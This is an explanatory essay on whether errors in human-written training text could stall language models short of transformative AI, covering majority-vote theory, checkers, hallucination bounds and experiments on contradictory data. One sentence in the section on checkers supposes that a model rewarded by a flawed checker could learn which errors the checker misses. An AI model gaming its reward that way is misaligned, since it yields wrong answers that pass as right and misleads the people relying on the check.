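# Could a plateau in AI capability delay transformative AI? Language models and the errors in human knowledge

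## What a plateau is, and why errors in human knowledge might cause one

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Large language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as "agents" that write software or operate a computer with little supervision. These models get most of their information from human writing, which is full of mistakes. Some critics argue that this limits how capable the models can become. A model could absorb everything people have written, they say, and still have no reliable way of identifying the errors, so progress would stall and the largest effects of AI would come later than many forecasters expect.

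Whether that follows depends on how developers train the models, and on what exactly would stall.

### How a model learns

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through a network of simple connected units and have it predict each next token. Whenever the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science of general-purpose AI, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

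The scoring rule gives the model a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is small when *p* is high and large when *p* is low. Suppose that after a certain phrase, 70 percent of documents continue with answer A and 30 percent with answer B. A model that gives A probability *q* and B probability 1 − *q* has an average penalty of −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. The best-scoring model therefore matches the proportions in the text, whether or not A is true.

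Developers then refine the model. Much of this work is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries something and a reward makes successful kinds of attempt more likely next time. The reward can come from people who judge the answers, in which case the model also learns from their misjudgments. It can also come from an automatic check, which is called *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards* (researchers usually write "verifiable"). For example, a model might attempt a programming task and receive a reward when its program passes a set of tests. A *checker* is anything that can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one without relying on what people have written about it.

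With a program that checks its work, an AI system can move far from the human material it started with. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, give the example of AlphaProof, a system for mathematics, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Leading language models now go through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so we could not predict much about where the technology is heading from an argument about pretraining alone.

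### Transformative AI, and three kinds of plateau

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace this definition to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. They say forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labor. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a level like this. For example, a person might give transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040.

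Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when many people use it, and when it measurably changes society. Transformative AI belongs to the last stage, so either a plateau in capability or slow adoption of existing capabilities can delay it.

"Plateau" itself has at least three meanings, and people slide between them.

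Capability can stop rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes OECD scenarios for 2030, one of which has AI capabilities remaining largely unchanged. The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots.

Capability can also keep rising, but more slowly. The OECD compares this to antibiotics, where researchers made one breakthrough after another from the 1940s to the 1960s and then ran out of easy discoveries.

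Alternatively, AI can keep improving, even quickly, at some abilities while never gaining others that matter. The history of the word "plateau" shows how easy this case is to overlook. In April 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that large language models (LLMs), and usually a broader class of related systems, will plateau before they reach the level of transformative AI, and he counted himself as one. In a footnote, he allowed for a weaker version, in which LLMs improve so slowly that another kind of AI gets there first.

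In June 2026 he added a note at the top saying that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of a plateau. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats the version before it. Yet nobody expects chess engines to take over the world. He wrote that he should have described a school of thought on which language models may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and can't become transformative without those other abilities. One could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would be stuck at 50 percent on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

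The trivia example is a joke, but it shows that whether a graph of AI progress flattens depends on what the test contains. Rising scores on a chess test are not evidence against Byrnes's revised claim, and chess ability could still be improving while scores on the mixed test stayed flat. Sarma and colleagues make much the same distinction when they ask whether the current trajectory will continue and, separately, whether it leads to the right destination. They mention an especially strong form of the skeptical answer, in which current systems may be unable either to reach general intelligence or to invent the designs that would. The second inability matters because language models that could invent such designs might help end their own plateau.

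Byrnes has largely withheld the reasons for his view, partly because he worries that sharing them would help someone build dangerous AI sooner, and he does not infer from the view that transformative AI is decades away. So the argument from errors in human knowledge is not his, but it leads most naturally to the kind of plateau he now describes. If wrong beliefs in the text hold models back only where nothing can correct them, then mathematics and programming can advance quickly while other fields stall. This makes the argument harder to refute, since even spectacular progress in mathematics is compatible with it. The argument is worth testing only if its proponents name the fields where they expect progress to stop, and do so before anyone looks at the results.

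### The argument

The neuroscientist Romain Brette published a short version of this argument in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* (2025). He criticizes the idea that a model knows whatever knowledge is in its training text, so that more text means more knowledge. This idea assumes that the text is consistent. If the text contains both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat, the model will give one answer or the other depending on how the user words the question.

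Brette thinks that training on good textbooks and leaving out conspiracy theories would not solve the problem, because science does not progress simply by accumulating observations and deductions. He cites Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and W. V. Quine, twentieth-century philosophers who challenged this picture. New theories replace old ones that contradict them, rival theories coexist, and working scientists know their fields to be full of paradoxes and diverging views. Scientists try to resolve these contradictions, but a statistical model of the literature leaves them unresolved. If you merge two confident statements, he writes, "you get a confident contradiction, not doubt." A larger corpus or a larger model would not help.

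That last step is partly right. In the example with answers A and B, pretraining does preserve a kind of doubt, because the model ends up giving A 70 percent and B 30 percent. But a user sees one answer at a time, in the confident tone of whichever documents it resembles. The disagreement shows up only if the user asks repeatedly: twenty tries would give roughly fourteen A's and six B's. The model's probabilities therefore reflect the dispute, but pretraining has done nothing to settle it, which is the most important part of Brette's complaint.

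His essay is about consistency and has nothing to say on dates. To get from there to a delay in transformative AI, the argument needs further steps. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Human writing contains contradictions and errors.
2. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing what people write, true or not.
3. Sorting the true from the false takes a signal from outside the writing.
4. Many important fields lack such a signal.
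5. Transformative AI needs success in those fields.

If all five premises hold, language models plateau short of transformative AI, and transformative AI arrives later than a forecast based on current trends. The premises require very different kinds of evidence.

**Premise 1** can be checked by counting. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia and used a language model with a search tool to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The system flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample (99 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0 percent). This is a lower bound because the system can miss contradictions. History articles had the highest rate, at 17.7 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for mathematics.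 The breakdown rests on few confirmed cases, so the order of the subjects is more reliable than the figures.

Wikipedia is among the more carefully edited parts of what models read, so it is safe to assume that the text as a whole contains errors. However, counting contradictions misses *shared errors*, which are mistakes that many sources make in the same way. *Random errors* differ from source to source. One author gets a date wrong and another gets a name wrong, but the majority is still right. When every source makes the same mistake, there is no contradiction to find, and reading more sources only adds to the apparent weight of evidence. The record of beliefs that researchers later overturned is a better guide to shared errors than any search of the text.

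**Premise 2** follows from the scoring rule, at least on a first reading, and both mathematics and studies of the insides of trained models provide relevant evidence. But predicting people well may require knowing when they are wrong. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) isolates this effect in a toy world where every subject has exactly one correct attribute. Each training example contains two facts in a row. In a small share of examples, random attributes replace the correct ones in both facts, much as true statements tend to cluster in the work of careful writers and false ones in the work of careless writers. A model that works out from the first fact whether the example is reliable can predict the second fact better. Training a model to reproduce text therefore also pushes it, in part, to keep track of what is true.

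Training a model to predict text also pushes it to continue an unreliable text unreliably. The premise still holds in an altered form, because a model may well encode the difference between true and false but not use it when it answers. This is more hopeful than the situation Brette describes, because later training might get the model to use that difference.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 3, which has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading, that nothing inside a body of text helps to separate its true claims from its false ones, cannot be right. One of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues describe concerns the French title Duke of Châtellerault. A Wikipedia table gave 1492 as the year the title was created, while the article on the title gave 1515. The article on the first duke shows that he was born in 1492, so a careful reader can settle the matter without leaving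 the encyclopedia. Writing also contains measurements, court records and lab results, which are evidence about the world and not just opinions about it.

On the weak reading, text alone cannot correct the errors that nearly all of it shares. Silver and Sutton argue for something close to this. They suggest that an agent that learned to reason from human thought might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago, in theistic terms 1,000 years ago, and by Newtonian mechanics 300 years ago. To get past each way of thinking, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and observe results. Without that contact with reality, Silver and Sutton write, an agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge."

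Controlled experiments can test this, because a researcher who writes the training text knows which statements in it are false. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models tend to prefer the correct answer even when their training documents contradict one another. Nobody can predict when this filtering will fail until someone explains why it works, but errors that agree with one another are the most likely cause.

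**Premise 4** is about which fields have a checker, and that depends more on the world than on models. Sutton was skeptical of language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. Patel has himself asked why models with so much memorized knowledge have made so few discoveries, but he suggested that pretraining gives them a good start, because they get some answers right and can build on those by learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that the models have "no ground truth" because nothing in a conversation shows them what the right thing to say would have been. Patel later brought up a model's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and asked why, if reinforcement learning on top of a language model could do that, it could not be extended to other domains. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because the goal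 is to find a proof and the work resembles computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

Yet Sutton does not support premise 4. He and Silver write that once agents act in the world there will be "no shortage of grounded signals," and they list many, including cost, error rates, exam results, health measurements and energy consumption. They overlook how much these signals differ in quality. A proof checker can respond in seconds, while a trial of whether a diet prolongs life takes decades. Carbon dioxide readings, which they propose as a reward for an agent working on global warming, reflect the activity of everyone on the planet, not just the agent's. A materials simulator, another of their examples, is fast, but people built it from existing theory, so it can pass on their mistakes. The premise is therefore better stated as a claim about how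 fast, cheap and trustworthy the available checks are.

The record of errors found and discoveries made in each field would count as evidence. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that most evidence on the benefits of AI reasoning methods still came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about whether the gains would spread to other fields.

**Premise 5** is a question for economics and forecasting. If software, engineering and other work with easily tested results can speed up growth tenfold, models could transform the world while remaining mediocre at history or nutrition. But if progress in those fields often depends on answers that are hard to test, such as whether a drug is safe in the long run or whether a policy works, then the models' weakest ability limits the speed of progress. Byrnes's revised formulation also depends on this premise,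 because the abilities he expects never to arrive must be ones that transformative AI needs.

Premise 1 is close to certain. If each of the other four premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 41 percent chance of holding. The argument can therefore easily fail even if no single step looks weak.

### Other explanations of a plateau

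A slowdown, if one came, would not by itself vindicate the argument, because at least three other causes could produce it.

- **Too little data.** Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.
- **The cost of computing.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing bill for a leading training run at about $500 million, and at $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, sums that companies may stop paying if revenue disappoints.
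- **No learning after training.** Patel sums up Sutton's position as the view that language models cannot learn on the job, so that no amount of scaling will do without a new design.

These causes should have different effects. A shortage of text should ease when developers find other data, such as video or the output of models whose answers a program can check. A shortage of money would lead to smaller or less frequent training runs. Models that cannot keep learning should do well on self-contained tasks and badly in jobs where a person would learn over months. Errors in the text should produce mistakes that match the ones people make and that persist as models grow. A gap in performance between mathematics and less checkable fields is weaker evidence of such errors than it looks, because reinforcement learning would work best where a checker exists even if every sentence in the training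 text were true.

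## Theory: when a model can be more accurate than the people it learned from

A simpler argument for a plateau does not depend on errors in the training text. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt expects progress from pretraining alone to slow down somewhere near peak human performance, because pretraining rewards models for imitating what people write. A model that has only been through pretraining explains physics well because people explain physics well, and once its explanations are about as good as the best human ones, it has nothing better to imitate. He therefore thinks such models are an exception to the common argument that human ability is not special, so a technology that improves quickly toward it will probably improve quickly past it.

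He adds two qualifications. First, developers can go beyond pretraining by training the model toward some measure of success or by building software around it that splits a problem into steps. Both methods might eventually make it far more capable than people. Second, the argument applies only to abilities the model learns from the text, such as knowledge of the law. Human skill does not limit the training process's own ability to find patterns in data.

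The usual reply is that prediction itself isn't limited to human accuracy. If an engineer trains the same kind of network on a weather station's readings, it will learn to predict the next reading, and its accuracy won't depend on how well people can make the same prediction. The same is true of server logs and DNA sequences. Any limit comes from the data, and it applies to essays because people wrote them.

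This narrows the argument but doesn't refute it. Some of what people publish, such as tables of measurements, resembles the output of a weather station, and a model could become better than anyone at predicting it. Even for essays, perfect prediction would take more than human ability, because the predictor would have to anticipate every kind of author. Cotton-Barratt accepts this, and thinks a perfect predictor of human writing would probably contain more implicit knowledge about the world than humanity has, but he expects real models to fall well short of it.

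But a good predictor does not necessarily give good answers. A model that perfectly predicts the moves of chess novices will blunder whenever a novice would. To get better moves from it, someone has to use its predictions differently.

### Choosing the most probable answer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model that only imitates can outperform every one of its sources. Their idealized setting has *k* experts who all face the same questions. For each question, one expert picked at random supplies the answer, and a reward function scores it. The model has unlimited data and can take any form, so training turns it into the best possible predictor, which is the average of the experts:

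f̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) · [f₁(*y* | *x*) + … + f_k(*y* | *x*)]

Here f₁(*y* | *x*) is the probability that expert 1 gives answer *y* to question *x*, and so on for the others.

Under these assumptions, a model that simply imitates the experts, drawing its answers at random from these probabilities, cannot beat the best expert. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it.

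A setting called *temperature* changes this. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, a 70–30 split between answers A and B shifts further toward A, whose share rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. As τ approaches zero, A's share approaches 100 percent. Since the model's probabilities are averages over the experts, always choosing the most probable answer is equivalent to a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues proved that if this vote scores higher than the best expert, so does random sampling at any low enough temperature.

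They give two cases in which the vote wins: a single expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes picks at random, and a group of specialists. Suppose a chemist always gets chemistry questions right and guesses among ten options on law questions, while a lawyer does the reverse. On an exam that is half chemistry and half law, each scores 55 percent. On a question in either field, the averaged model assigns a probability of 55 percent to the right answer and 5 percent to each of the nine wrong ones. Sampling at τ = 1 also scores 55 percent on average, but always choosing the most probable answer scores 100 percent.

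To test this, the researchers trained small networks on games drawn from about a billion played on the chess website Lichess in 2023. Each network saw only games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500 on the Glicko-2 scale, where higher is better. It received the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players making different blunders.

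The third network did not get past its limit of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. In positions that came up often, the players in this group chose moves more similar to one another's than players in the groups with lower limits did. They write that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with random mistakes added. If they are right, this is a small example of a plateau, because the method stops working once the mistakes that remain are ones that most players make. Another possible explanation is the size of the networks. They all had 50 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and perhaps a network that small cannot play much better than 1500 without seeing the board.

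Zhang and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the success of the other two. A model's ability to remove errors from what people do isn't evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could.

### The vote, worked by hand

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the first jury theorem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, such as guilty and innocent, and assumes that the voters are competent and independent of one another.

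If eleven independent sources are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that exactly *m* of them are right is C(11, *m*) · 0.6^*m* · 0.4^(11−*m*), where C(11, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* sources out of eleven. The majority is right when *m* is at least 6, and adding up the chances from *m* = 6 to *m* = 11 gives about 75 percent. With 101 such sources, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

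Now suppose that a common mistake makes each source right only 40 percent of the time, and that all the wrong sources give the same wrong answer. By the same sum, with 0.4 and 0.6 exchanged, the majority would be right about 25 percent of the time, less often than a single source chosen at random. With 101 sources, the majority would be right only about 2 percent of the time.

The agreement among the mistaken sources matters as much as the 40 percent figure. If their answers were scattered over twenty different wrong ones, 40 percent would easily be enough for the right answer to get the most votes. So whether a vote helps depends on how often people are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer.

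Real questions include some that most sources get right and some that most get wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that voters are rarely independent, and they proved a replacement for Condorcet's theorem in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups." As an invented example, suppose sources are right 70 percent of the time on three quarters of all questions, and 30 percent of the time on the remaining quarter, where a misconception is popular. Any one source is right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority of eleven is right about 92 percent of the time on the ordinary questions and 8 percent on the others, or 71 percent overall. As more sources are added, the figure approaches 75 percent, whereas with independent sources it would approach 100. A larger corpus would therefore help, but only up to a limit set by the share of questions on which most sources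 are right. This is the most precise version of Brette's complaint that a larger corpus would not help.

Polling several models instead of several people doesn't get around this if the models learned the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

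The pattern is similar in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Averaging three forecasts therefore reduces the variance by about 15 percent at *r* = 0.77 and 53 percent at *r* = 0.2.

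More capable models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had substantially more correlated errors. The chess result follows the same pattern, but neither finding proves that the errors come from human text, because models also share training methods and designs.

### Three routes past the sources

Voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways and tested each in a world of fictional people, places and facts. Simulated experts wrote sentences about this world, some of them false, and the researchers trained language models on the text.

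**Averaging out errors** works the same way as the vote. In a simulation of 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, a model that always chose its most probable answer got over 80 percent right. It could do this, even though 40 percent was too little in the calculation above, because the simulated experts drew their false facts independently. Their wrong answers were therefore scattered, and the right one was still the most common.

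**Picking the right expert** can work where most people are wrong in the same way. Imagine ten specialists in ten fields, and a question about chemistry on which the nine non-chemists share a misconception. If all ten write equally often about chemistry, the misconception gets 90 percent of the text and wins the vote. If the chemist writes more than nine times as much about chemistry as each of the others, the right answer wins. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model can outperform both only if

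E[(reward of *a* − reward of *b*) · (share of text by *a* − share of text by *b*)] > 0,

where E is the average over all test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more of the text about it.

In their experiment, each expert knew either 1 or 10 percent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas, and wrote mostly about those areas. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. The researchers present this as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but the experts' false facts still appear to have been drawn independently at random, so the experiment tests specialization more than misconceptions. The assumption that people write mostly about what they know seems reasonable for cryptography, which few people write about unless they have studied it, but much less plausible for nutrition. And where the specialists themselves are wrong,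 as they were before every major scientific revision, the model has no correct expert to follow.

**Combining knowledge** can produce answers that none of the sources contained. If one source states that Ana works for a company and another states where that company is based, a model might work out which city Ana's employer is in, although neither source gives that answer. Abreu and colleagues tested questions for which no single expert knew both facts. Their model got 34 percent right, against 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its score to more than 60 percent.

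This route matters most for the argument about errors, because combining facts can also expose a false one, such as Wikipedia's mistaken date for the title Duke of Châtellerault. But the researchers removed all false facts from the text in this experiment, so it cannot show how well models combine knowledge when some of it is wrong. Experiments that train models on contradictory text come closer to testing this.

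The taxonomy's authors acknowledge that it leaves out the discovery of skills that none of the sources had. Its three routes also don't help when everyone who wrote about a question made the same mistake and nothing else in the text contradicts it.

### What a checker adds

Voting selects the right answer only if it is the most common one, but a checker can identify it even if it appears only once. Suppose a model is right 2 percent of the time on a type of hard problem. The chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so a perfect checker has about an 87 percent chance of finding a right answer. This can work even if every source the model learned from was wrong, as long as the model sometimes produces a different answer that is right.

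Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5 percent of wrong ones. In 100 tries, the model gives on average 2 right answers and 98 wrong ones. The checker accepts all the right answers and 4.9 of the wrong ones, so only 2 in 6.9 accepted answers, about 29 percent, are right.

More tries do not help much. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. If *p* is the chance that a try is right, *t* the share of right answers that the checker accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the chance of submitting a right answer after *N* tries is

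(*a*/*s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), with *a* = *tp* and *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

In the example, this comes to 15 percent after 10 tries and 29 percent after both 100 and 1,000. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the result approaches *a*/*s*, the proportion of accepted answers that are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already shown that false acceptances set such a ceiling however much computing is used. It also found that the best number of tries is often below ten when a wrong answer has serious consequences.

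A better checker quickly raises the accuracy a model can reach. If the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers instead of 5 percent, about 67 percent of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts only 0.1 percent of wrong answers, 95 percent are right. A program that checks formal proofs almost never accepts a wrong one, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly, which helps explain why AI has done so well in mathematics.

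The difficulty of the problem matters just as much. With the original checker, which accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 29 to 83 percent if the model were right 20 percent of the time instead of 2. The same checker is fairly trustworthy on problems the model can often solve but misleading on those at the edge of the model's ability, where discoveries are most likely to be. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a related effect in practice. The share of solutions that passed an automatic check but failed human inspection rose with the difficulty of the test, and drawing more samples did not remove the problem.

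In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model in the 29 percent case would receive most of its rewards for wrong answers, and it might then learn which errors the checker misses.

The figure of 87 percent is optimistic too, because real tries are not independent. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model, solves problems from the mathematics test MATH 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96 percent of them. The real figure is 61 percent, because the model fails almost every time on 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. As the number of tries grows, the share of problems with at least one right answer still reaches 98 percent, while the majority answer stays right on only about 43 percent.

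Where no automatic check exists, developers often use other language models as judges. These are checkers only in a loose sense, since they learned from much the same text as the models they judge. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight such judges. Adding judges can make things worse, because if a majority vote multiplies the false acceptances by more than the correct ones, a smaller share of the accepted answers will be right. This condition held on the mathematics problems, but not on a test of graduate-level science. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when researchers use judges to compare two AI systems. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, counting every judge's vote as independent evidence produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared once the analysis allowed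 for correlated votes.

### Why a calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods

All of these calculations concern answers that the text or the model produces repeatedly. Facts that appear only once cause a different problem, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where "hallucinate" means to state a plausible falsehood. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it rates as likely make up the same share of its output as of real text. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, because a model whose share was too high or too low could lower its penalty by rescaling its probabilities.

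The proof uses an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much one has not yet seen. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species she caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to statements about birthdays. If 20 percent of those in the training text appear only once, then about 20 percent of such statements in fresh text will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated model has to produce unfamiliar birthdays about that often. But it can only guess the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

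Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know." With at least 99 percent probability, the rate of false answers is no lower than

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. For birthdays, with *s* = 0.2, *E* = 364, *N* = 100 million and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18 percent.

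This follows from a more general theorem, which describes a setting where generating true statements is harder than recognizing them. A test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If this rule misclassifies 10 percent of the test, then about 20 percent or more of what the model generates will be false, again assuming calibration and many more false possibilities than true ones.

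The result applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from a pattern. It does not cover arithmetic, where Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to make things up. It also does not cover facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original bound also needs an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts. Without it, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound no longer rules anything out.

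The theorem gives little support to the argument for a plateau, because it is about true facts that appear too rarely in the text, and the argument is about false beliefs that are too common there. Kalai and colleagues assume the text has no errors, to show that models would hallucinate even then. About such errors, they say only that they may make things worse.

Abstaining can bring the lower bound down to zero. A calibrated model says "I don't know" only about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. Later training can make the model say it much more often, and then the model is no longer calibrated in the required sense and δ becomes large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything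 else. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore true of models straight out of pretraining, but the paper cautions that this does not make hallucination inevitable. Abstaining makes a model more trustworthy but does not increase what it can discover.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing never lowers a model's score. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75 percent likely to be right, since at exactly 75 percent the expected score from guessing is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

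They tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For GPT-5, this lowered the share of right answers from 49 to 42 percent but cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent. The more careful version looks worse under ordinary scoring, which gives developers a reason not to use it. The remedy catches guesses because they tend to change the second time. But a misconception that the model has absorbed from thousands of documents would probably produce the same answer twice, so the remedy would miss it.

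## Experiments that train models on contradictory or faulty data

Researchers who write the training text themselves know which statements in it are false, but they are limited to small models and invented errors. The most thorough work of this kind is *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by Konstantin Krestnikov. He did more than 500 training runs, mostly on mathematics problems, and withdrew several of his earlier conclusions when a better measurement contradicted them.

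### Random errors against one consistent error

For the main experiment, Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the mistakes were random. One solution might turn 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* into 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15, and the next would go wrong in some other way. In another version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem shared the same error, a single false rule such as always expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

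He then looked at how a trained model divided its probability between the right solution and all the wrong solutions that his program could have written for the same problem, about twelve on average with random errors:

share = P(right) / [P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50 percent, and so would a perfect predictor, since half the solutions are right. A share above 50 percent therefore means that the model leans toward the truth more than its text does. These are the shares, in percent, for networks of four sizes (parameters are the same thing as weights):

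| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, only the largest network favored the right solution. The smaller networks' low figures are partly an artifact, because a weak model gives some probability to wrong solutions it has never seen, and across a dozen of them this adds up. When Krestnikov trained networks on similar problems without any errors, the right answer got 99.7 percent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 percent at 3.5 million. The smaller networks might therefore have a slight preference for the right solution that doesn't show in the figures. On a second set of texts, which he built differently, networks already favored the right solution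 at 12 million parameters, and at 86 million the preference was 59.4 percent.

When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, every network favored the right solution on slightly under 50 percent of problems, mainly because the wrong solutions were about half a token shorter on average. A shorter string has fewer probabilities to multiply together, so its total probability tends to be higher. When both solutions had the same length, the networks favored each about equally often.

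### What happens when the model can predict the error

A model cannot predict random errors as it can errors that follow a consistent rule. Krestnikov tested whether this predictability is what matters, using larger networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and test problems that they had not seen in training. Each wrong answer to a multiplication was now the right answer plus one of ten fixed amounts. The amount depended on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem, which is a pattern a network can learn. For comparison, he trained other networks on text with randomly chosen wrong answers, and he scored both groups against the same set of 17 or 18 possible wrong answers per problem.

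At 474 million parameters, the right answer's share was 54.9 percent when the errors were unpredictable, about 5 points above the baseline, and 43.4 percent when they were predictable, about 7 points below it. The shares were almost the same at 3.08 billion parameters, at 56.6 and 43.7 percent. When the amount depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was just under 50 percent.

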